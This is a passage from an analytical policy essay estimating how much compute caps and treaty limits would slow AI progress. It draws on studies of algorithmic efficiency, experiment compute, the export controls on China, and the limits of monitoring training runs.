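None of these figures accounts properly for inference. A reasoning model gets part of its ability from the compute it uses while answering, so counting only training compute makes it look more efficient than it is. Leaving out the inference that AI companies use for research has the same effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what developers spend on inference for research.

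### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Tenfold growth in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in architecture can explain a gain that large, and offers two other explanations.

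Better data is one explanation for AI progress other than compute. Early developers trained models on barely filtered web pages, while later ones select the text carefully and generate much of it with other models. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in a year. To the extent that better data explains the gains, limiting the size of training runs would do little to stop them, because a developer can improve its data without making its training runs larger.

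The other explanation is scale-dependent innovation, meaning improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested for it by training small models with old and new methods. They define the gain from a new method as f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C/f(C). The gain f is constant for an ordinary improvement and rises with C for a scale-dependent one.

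The researchers began with ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component of a model at a time to see how much it contributed. They tested five kinds of component, including the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the way the model represents word order. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the change of architecture described below, these changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they did not test, the total stayed below 100 times, compared with the 22,000 times that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had found.

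The group then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which it replaced after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The gap between a modern transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017 stayed about the same at every size.

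The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022, a group at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that parameter count and data should grow at the same rate. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew.

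Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the move from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times as efficient, the Chinchilla correction contributed another 3.7×, and everything else contributed 2.6×. Together these made training about 3,360 times as efficient, a gain of 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, multiply to about 1,309×, which is 88 percent of the total gain on a log scale (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360).

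The group extrapolated from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs at least 100,000 times larger. They also could not tune the LSTMs as thoroughly as others have tuned transformers over the years, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the group varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25 percent either way. Their study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho mentions a 2025 experiment by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms also changed how performance grew with compute.

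Without more compute, less than 88 percent of the efficiency gains would have vanished, because scale-dependent methods still help small runs, just not as much. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations make training about 20 times as efficient. Projecting backwards from 2023 at the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues use puts notable training runs at that size in about 2013.

Suppose a cap had held runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP from 2013 and researchers had still found the same methods. Effective compute would have grown 20-fold by 2023. In reality, compute grew 1.3 million-fold and efficiency 3,360-fold, so effective compute grew more than 4 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, growth under the cap would have been only 14 percent of actual growth. The simple accounting puts the compute share over that decade at 63 percent, but on these numbers 86 percent of the growth depended on using more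 compute.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of the same size grows by 63 percent a year, because the transformer's lead widens with scale, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer does not grow. Someone using the LSTM baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the methods had not changed.

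### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues describe the disagreement with two simple models, in which C is now capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual one is

C = A × T

Here, better algorithms multiply the effect of the available compute. If compute stops growing, capability still grows at the rate of A, and the last column of the table above applies.

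Their second model is an extreme case of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second model, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose both are 100, so that capability is 10,000. If researchers make the algorithms ten times better without more compute, capability rises to 100,000 in the first model but stays at 10,000 in the second until compute grows. If compute then rises tenfold, capability in the second model increases a hundredfold, to a million, because the extra compute makes the better algorithms useful. If this model is right, a cap would be very effective while it lasted, but lifting it quickly could be dangerous.

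Cunningham and colleagues accept that the results of Gundlach and colleagues rule out the first model as a description of the past, but they do not conclude that the second describes a future with a cap. Developers may have found algorithms that favour scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects five times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best on this year's computers. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for such methods, and might learn to get steadily more out of small runs, as university laboratories with few chips already try to do. Progress would then slow sharply at first and partly recover later.

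In one public contest, entrants race to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of performance on eight H100 chips. They cannot use more chips, so they have to find better methods. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest's records to estimate how fast training efficiency grew at that scale between 2019 and 2026. The estimate is 1.6× a year with the data held fixed, and about 2.2× with a rough allowance for better data. Efficiency kept growing without more compute, but more slowly than the usual estimate of threefold a year.

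If efficiency growth fell from 3× to 1.6× a year when compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 17 percent of its old pace, and at 2.2× it would continue at 29 percent. The simple accounting gives 41 percent, and the extreme case of scale dependence gives zero. The contest is only a rough guide to what a capped industry would do. Some of the winning tricks exploit the rules or work only at that size, which makes progress look faster than it was. But the entrants have far less money and staff than a frontier company, and they have to keep to small changes in a fixed kind of model. A company under a cap could try to replace the transformer, and Gundlach thinks efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude if researchers could make changes that large.

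## Estimating how far less compute slows algorithmic research

A cap that restricts experiments may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. The simple accounting of compute's share omits this effect, since it assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its old rate after compute stops growing. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, another family of models, are similar.

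### What past innovations needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much compute individual discoveries had used. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. He chose these two models because their developers had described the training in detail. For each improvement, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the original paper. He also worked out the combined speed of the chips used.

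Many of the totals are small. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 at full speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, in many cases because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result and so can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips. Work on ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run's memory over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

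Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep twice that many H100s unmonitored. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

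But the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed real training, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research. But 10²⁴ FLOP is the total for all the experiments behind one innovation, so a rule that banned only single runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow all of those experiments.

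The catalogue probably understates how much compute research takes. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model. It also leaves out everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and all of post-training. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

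Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates methods that help even when compute is scarce from those that need a lot of it. The first group yielded gains equivalent to as much as 3.5 times the compute, but the most valuable methods were in the second. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent, but its advantage grows with scale, so a researcher limited to small runs might well have discovered it and underrated it.

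### When experiments are the bottleneck

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and research compute also grew at a steady rate.

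They describe research with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = k × Eᵃ / Aᵇ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly research responds to compute. If a is 0.5, researchers with four times the compute make progress twice as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling efficiency halves the rate of further improvement.

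Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if Eᵃ grows as fast as Aᵇ, which means that in the long run

growth rate of A = (a/b) × growth rate of E

If the growth rate of compute halves, efficiency and training compute both grow half as fast, and so does the time horizon. For example, if research compute had been growing fivefold a year and slowed to 2.2-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

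Freezing experiment compute slows algorithmic progress more than the simple accounting suggests. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year, b is 1, and experiment compute then stops growing. Efficiency keeps rising, but by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor. After five years it is 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only the compute differs. Under the theory, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after the researchers corrected for larger models having too little training data for their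 size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

That is decent support for the link between compute and capability, though it comes from only two families and the curve flattens a little at the top. It does not test the assumption about research, and the result for caps depends on that assumption. When the group added human researchers to the model, using an estimate for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. With the same numbers, if compute had been growing fivefold a year and then stopped growing, a staff growing 1.6-fold a year would sustain about 12 percent of the old pace in the long run.

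The group estimated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks 50 percent of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that succeed 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. If the returns to compute also diminish, as they may, given the flattening curve, even the week-long milestone would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

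Compute growth may slow even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result, which would push a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. If growth does slow, a cap would cause less delay than the past trend implies.

Recent evidence from Anthropic fits the theory less well. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report which found that AI progress at the company sped up in late 2025, but not because training compute grew faster. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The finding rests on Anthropic's private data and its internal measure of capability. The quoted passage also rules out only training compute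 as the cause, not experiment compute. The finding still suggests that labour matters more than Whitfill and colleagues assume, at least when AI systems supply it.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

A cap could also reduce the compute a company already has for research. Simulations with an adapted version of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, suggest that a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of about six (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8).

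The simulated company cuts its experiments, automated researchers and final training runs by the same proportion. After the cut, its compute and staff stay constant, as they do in the comparison case, which has no cut. The company keeps the models it has already trained, so its capability does not fall. But a better algorithm helps only with training done after its discovery, and the company can now do much less training.

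A short derivation gives nearly the same answer as the simulations. Let M be the effective compute accumulated in the company's best model, and T the training compute it uses per year. Each year of training adds T × A to M, so

growth rate of M = T × A / M

Now compare a capped company with an uncapped one at the moment each reaches the same M. The capped company's T is smaller by a factor of c. It has taken longer to get there, though, and has had more time to improve its algorithms, which are better by some factor s. Its progress is therefore slower by a factor of

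N = c / s

Its research is slower because it has c times less experiment compute, which slows research by a factor of cᵃ, and because its algorithms are already s times better, which makes further improvements sᵇ times harder to find. So A grows cᵃ × sᵇ times more slowly.

In the long run M and A grow in a fixed ratio. If A grew too fast relative to M, then T × A / M would rise and M would speed up until the ratio was restored. Both growth rates must therefore slow by the same factor:

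N = cᵃ × sᵇ

Substituting s = c/N gives N¹⁺ᵇ = cᵃ⁺ᵇ, and therefore

N = c^((a + b)/(1 + b))

With a = 0.5, b = 1 and a tenfold cut, N is 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The capped company reaches each level of capability with algorithms about 1.8 times better than its uncapped rival had at that level, so it is not a full ten times slower. It is ten times slower right after the cut, then recovers as its algorithms improve.

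The table shows the slowdown from a tenfold cut for other values of the exponents.

| Response of research to compute (a) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The slowdown is large even when research depends only weakly on compute, because training shrinks tenfold. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, better algorithms can make up for little of that loss, and N approaches 10. Noahpinion cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research probably are getting harder to find, which would make the right-hand columns more realistic. Whitfill and colleagues, in their version with human researchers, use an OpenAI estimate that implies a is about 0.3 if b is 1, which gives a slowdown of 4.5.

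The exponent a is poorly known. Its value in the AI Futures Model comes from polling AI researchers, and the formula assumes that it stays the same across a tenfold change in compute. This assumption is more plausible once AI systems do most of the research and experiments are the main constraint than it is today. A simulated cut two years before the full automation of coding slows progress by a factor of about five instead of six. Most of the spread in the simulations comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving now. The model also treats training as one continuous run, which overstates how well the capped company would do, since real developers sometimes have to start again from scratch.

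### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Once AI systems can do a researcher's job, a company could expand its research workforce enormously without hiring anyone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether this would lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. It describes the need for experiments as one of the strongest objections to this idea.

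Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually limits what any number of researchers can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

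F = (γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The next table shows the formula's results for a tenfold cut in experiment compute. The equal weights on compute and labour are illustrative, and research effort before the cut is set to 1.

| σ | Effort with the same researchers | Effort with 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 33 |
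| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If a company has only its present staff, changing σ alters the speed of research by less than a factor of five. With 100 times as many researchers, research either speeds up 33-fold or stays at a tenth of its old speed, depending on σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. This approach gives a σ of 2.58, the value in the first row.

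They then tried another measure of compute, the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

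Neither result is solid. In the first version, σ falls from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. The second version assumes that experiment compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiment compute was about nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

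They suggest a company could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, though using AI systems as the labour would cost less. A still cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that σ cannot settle the question by itself. The formula describes how labour and compute combine at a given moment. Over time, better algorithms let the same chips do more, including run more experiments, so research might accelerate even if extra labour achieves little at first. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, however, better algorithms make each experiment and the frontier model more powerful in the same proportion, so a company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments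 as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to keep pace with the frontier or small ones are enough.

Automated researchers need chips to run on, too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the compute needed to run them but not the compute needed for experiments. A cap on total research compute restricts both uses, so a company under such a cap might have enough compute for experiments or for 100 times as many researchers, but not necessarily for both.

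Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that progress would accelerate without more compute or staff if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9 percent per point, though they think it has been rising. Holding compute constant should therefore still slow progress over time, but that could change if the gain reaches 15 percent.

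### Limits on runs and limits on total compute

Barnett's finding and the sixfold slowdown need not conflict, because they concern different restrictions. His catalogue shows that many useful discoveries could be made under a limit on the compute used for each one. The tenfold-cut model reduces all the compute a company can use for research, including what it spends on failed experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

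The company with a million H100s performs about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. At the 10²⁴ FLOP that Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028, it could run the published experiments behind 12,000 innovations a year. After a tenfold cut it could still run those behind 1,200, far more than anyone publishes. If research needed compute only for the published experiments, neither a limit on total compute nor one on single runs would matter much. But most of the compute probably goes to the search for innovations, since OpenAI would hardly have used 90 percent of its research compute outside final training runs if it could have found what it needed with so little. A limit on total compute restricts that search, unlike a limit on single runs.

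A limit on single runs could make some research easier. If the largest permitted run is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same company can test its ideas at that size thousands of times a year, so it would no longer be short of near-frontier experiments. On Whitfill and Wu's second measure, this would speed up the search for better algorithms at the permitted size. The company still could not use those algorithms in a larger model or find out which ideas work only at larger scale.

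Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap covers all of a company's capability research. They roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They say they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

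A one-year delay is at least plausible. A company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, as in their example, would have to cut that compute by a factor of 4.3 to get down to 15 percent. With constant total compute and the exponents a = 0.5 and b = 1, the formula implies that progress would be about three times slower. But a percentage cap lets research compute grow with the company's total compute. If experiments are the bottleneck, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the capped company eventually follows the same path it would have followed without the cap, delayed by the time its compute takes to grow 4.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the company's compute grows at that rate, the delay is about 1.2 years.

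By the same reasoning, if compute resumes growing 3.3-fold a year right after the cut, even a tenfold cut leaves the company less than two years behind, and the gap stops widening. The sixfold slowdown lasts only while the company's compute stays frozen at the lower level, which would require capping the amount of research compute rather than its share.

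## Estimating how far effort shifts from scale to algorithms

If the size of training runs is capped, a company still has its researchers, its revenue and most of its chips. Since it cannot build a bigger model, it has good reason to put more of these resources into better training methods, post-training, longer reasoning and the software that turns a model into an agent. If enough effort shifted to these areas, AI would advance about as fast as before, and regulators would lose their easiest way to track it.

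### The break-even

If training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, efficiency would have to grow 15-fold a year to keep progress at the same pace after a freeze on compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is ln 15 / ln 3, or about 2.5 times its former rate. More generally, if compute accounts for a share s of progress, efficiency has to grow 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before.

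A smaller shift would still shorten the delay. If efficiency growth rose from threefold to fivefold a year, progress would continue at 59 percent of its old pace instead of 41 percent.

The break-even is lower if efficiency already grows faster. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for all of training, it would need to grow only 1.7 times as fast to break even. But if it grows only 1.6-fold a year once runs stop getting bigger, as in the contest to train a small model on eight chips, it would need to grow almost six times as fast.

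Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort gives a rough idea of what a 2.5-fold speed-up would take. If the pace of research is proportional to effort, compute and labour have equal weights, and experiment compute stays fixed, a company would need 4.4 times as many researchers when σ is 2.58 and six times as many when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, even an unlimited staff would only double the pace. These figures apply when the cap begins. If ideas get harder to find, the company would have to keep adding researchers to maintain the faster pace.

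Moving chips from training to experiments would not help much either. Final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so diverting all of that share would give the company 11 percent more for experiments. If research speed scales with experiment compute to the power of 0.5, research would go about 5 percent faster. To break even, the company would need six times the experiment compute. It might gain more from testing every idea at the largest permitted size, but nobody has measured that effect.

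In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts doubts that companies trade scale against algorithms at all. Staff who work on scaling up may not be able to switch to inventing algorithms, and a lack of money does not seem to hold algorithmic research back. A company that could easily have improved its algorithms faster already had reason to do so, because a method that halves the compute a run needs is worth as much as a second set of chips, with or without a cap. If companies have passed up such improvements, one possible reason is that growing companies neglect methods they expect to outgrow.

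### Chinese developers under export controls

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) describes the ban as a de facto limit on compute. The limit is incomplete because Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the controls took effect, smuggled in more, and rented others through the cloud.

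Some of these companies have still achieved strong results with few resources. The founder of the start-up 01.AI said that its Yi-Lightning model cost $3 million to train, compared with an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. In December 2024, Yi-Lightning tied for seventh place with the original GPT-4o on a leaderboard based on users' ratings. Hampton warns that a single ranking can mislead and that details about the model are scarce.

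GPT-4 was also about 20 months old by then. In that time, efficiency would grow sixfold if it tripled every year, or about 100-fold at the 16-fold yearly rate that Scher found for catching up. The claimed saving of roughly 30-fold falls between the two, so ordinary catching up could explain it without any extra inventiveness caused by scarcity.

DeepSeek's R1, the better-known case, did about as well on some benchmarks as OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts o1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times R1's. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

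DeepSeek invented some of its methods itself. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and its group relative policy optimization simplifies reinforcement learning by comparing several answers to the same question. So a company with few chips can do excellent research. But nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with more chips, and it may have been inventive in spite of the shortage. Hampton describes a Chinese laboratory that was held back by scarcity. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora, the laboratory was working on similar techniques but lacked the compute to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds.

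Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, thinks developers with little compute probably innovate more slowly than those with a lot. Large developers can run more experiments, gain more from methods whose benefit grows with scale, and pay for better researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho adds that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. He accepts that scarcity can also help, because a small developer can try a risky method, while a company with a huge training run loses far more if the method fails.

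That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google's researchers needed little compute to invent the transformer, and the company's talent may have mattered more than its compute. The capability gap between American and Chinese models is better evidence. If scarcity made developers much more inventive, Chinese companies should have been narrowing that gap even with a constant disadvantage in chips. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap has changed much. Efficiency would then have grown at about the same rate on both sides, which suggests that scarcity shifted little effort from scale to algorithms. But data on companies' total compute are poor, and Chinese companies' compute kept growing under the export controls, so they never faced anything like a freeze.

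### Inventing and adopting

Developers with few chips get much of their efficiency by adopting what others have discovered. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

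But adopting others' algorithms has limits. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying were enough. A follower also needs time to work out what the leader did and train its own model, while the leader keeps improving. Ho doubts that copying, even combined with distillation, makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

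Under a cap that applied to everyone, companies could copy only from older models and from rivals of their own size. R1's apparent tenfold saving over o1 is therefore a poor guide to how fast the whole industry would reach new capabilities.

The comparison with China has another limitation, which weakens the case for caps. A cap on the compute used in a single training run would leave OpenAI or Google with far more chips for experiments than DeepSeek has ever had, and with better-paid researchers. Export controls have not shown what such companies can do when they lose only the option of scaling up.

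### Gains without any training

Companies can also get more out of a model they already have. An agent works inside a harness, software that lets the model edit files, run programs and see the results. The same model can score very differently on programming tests such as SWE-bench depending on the harness. Skill files, short documents written by people to explain how to do a particular job, also help. In early tests, they raised the share of tasks that agents completed by about 16 percentage points. A government could hardly control either, because a harness can be a few hundred lines of code and a skill file is plain text.

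Another method is to let the model try again until a program confirms that the answer is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success (p = 0.5), a second attempt raises the overall success rate to 75 percent and a third raises it to 88 percent. At p = 0.05, it takes 14 attempts for the overall rate to pass 50 percent. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the checker makes no mistakes. But a model often fails the same task repeatedly for the same reason, and many tasks have no reliable checker. Extra attempts also use inference compute, which a cap on total compute could restrict but a cap on training runs would not.

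These gains probably level off. People have been refining prompts for several years, and the improvements may already be shrinking. Harnesses are newer and still improving quickly. Teams of agents that divide the work could add more, but they use a lot of inference and may not work reliably until the underlying models are stronger. Nobody has measured how much total improvement remains. A doubling or tripling of what a fixed model can do is a reasonable guess, and a tenfold gain looks less likely.

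If a tripling means that the model can complete tasks three times as long, it has the same effect as using about 11 times the training compute, based on the relation Whitfill and colleagues found between compute and time horizon. That would replace about a year and a half of compute growth at fivefold per year. A doubling would replace about one year. Companies would have made some of these improvements without a cap, so only the extra ones count as displacement. But all of them matter to a regulator, because a model that was safe when the regulator approved it may be much more capable two years later.

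### Why a fixed limit loses force

As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed FLOP limit restricts capabilities less and inspectors' work gets harder. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the smallest group of chips that governments have to monitor. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

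Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. The table shows how many years would pass before a smaller number of chips could train it in the same time.

| Efficiency growth per year | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 100 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The last column uses the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, the groups of chips inspectors must look for would become hard to find in about four years. The table's estimates are too pessimistic if the best new methods only help in large training runs. They leave out improvements in chips, which would make the same computing power easier to hide.

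A single discovery can bring years of algorithmic progress at once, without the warning that steady growth gives. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They also worry that researchers could find an entirely different way of building AI that needs much less compute, and that a FLOP limit might not restrain it at all.

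Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, rival countries can no longer make an agreement that works without trust, since either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Governments can slow progress toward that point with little sacrifice, but stopping it might take measures that look authoritarian or a general slowdown in economic progress.

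### Lowering the limit

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² FLOP within about four years to keep the same capability out of reach. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in a week, so the limit would then apply to university groups and small companies, and governments would have to check far more computers.

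To decide how quickly to lower the limit, a regulator would also have to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Estimates differ widely, so the schedule would be partly guesswork, though lowering the limit would still slow the growth of effective compute. If the regulator cut the limit to a third each year while efficiency grew tenfold, the effective compute of the largest legal run would still more than triple every year. The error would be larger if researchers kept new methods secret.

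### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research itself. Article VIII of their treaty covers new training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs. It also covers methods for training across many scattered sites, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and advances in chip manufacturing. An international body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

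Scher and colleagues call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea. They want it to be narrow, and would allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models. But the same training methods often work for both these applications and general models. A better optimizer for a medical model may also improve a general language model, so researchers in the permitted fields would sometimes need a ruling on their own results. The ban on better chips would also keep permitted uses of AI more expensive than they need to be.

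Article IX, on enforcement, would have each country set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

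That may be right for a short ban, since those people work for known employers and need a lot of chips, but it would become less true over time. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more than eight H100s.

The treaty's stronger check on illegal research is monitoring training runs, where an unapproved method would be evidence of it. This works only for runs that inspectors can see, so a discovery that let people train a dangerous model on 16 chips would defeat both the research ban and the monitoring.

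Governments have kept research secret before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about certain nuclear topics as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979, the government took *The Progressive* to court over its plan to reveal how the hydrogen bomb worked, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. After the Cold War, an international centre kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Governments might similarly have more success paying AI researchers to do something else than threatening them.

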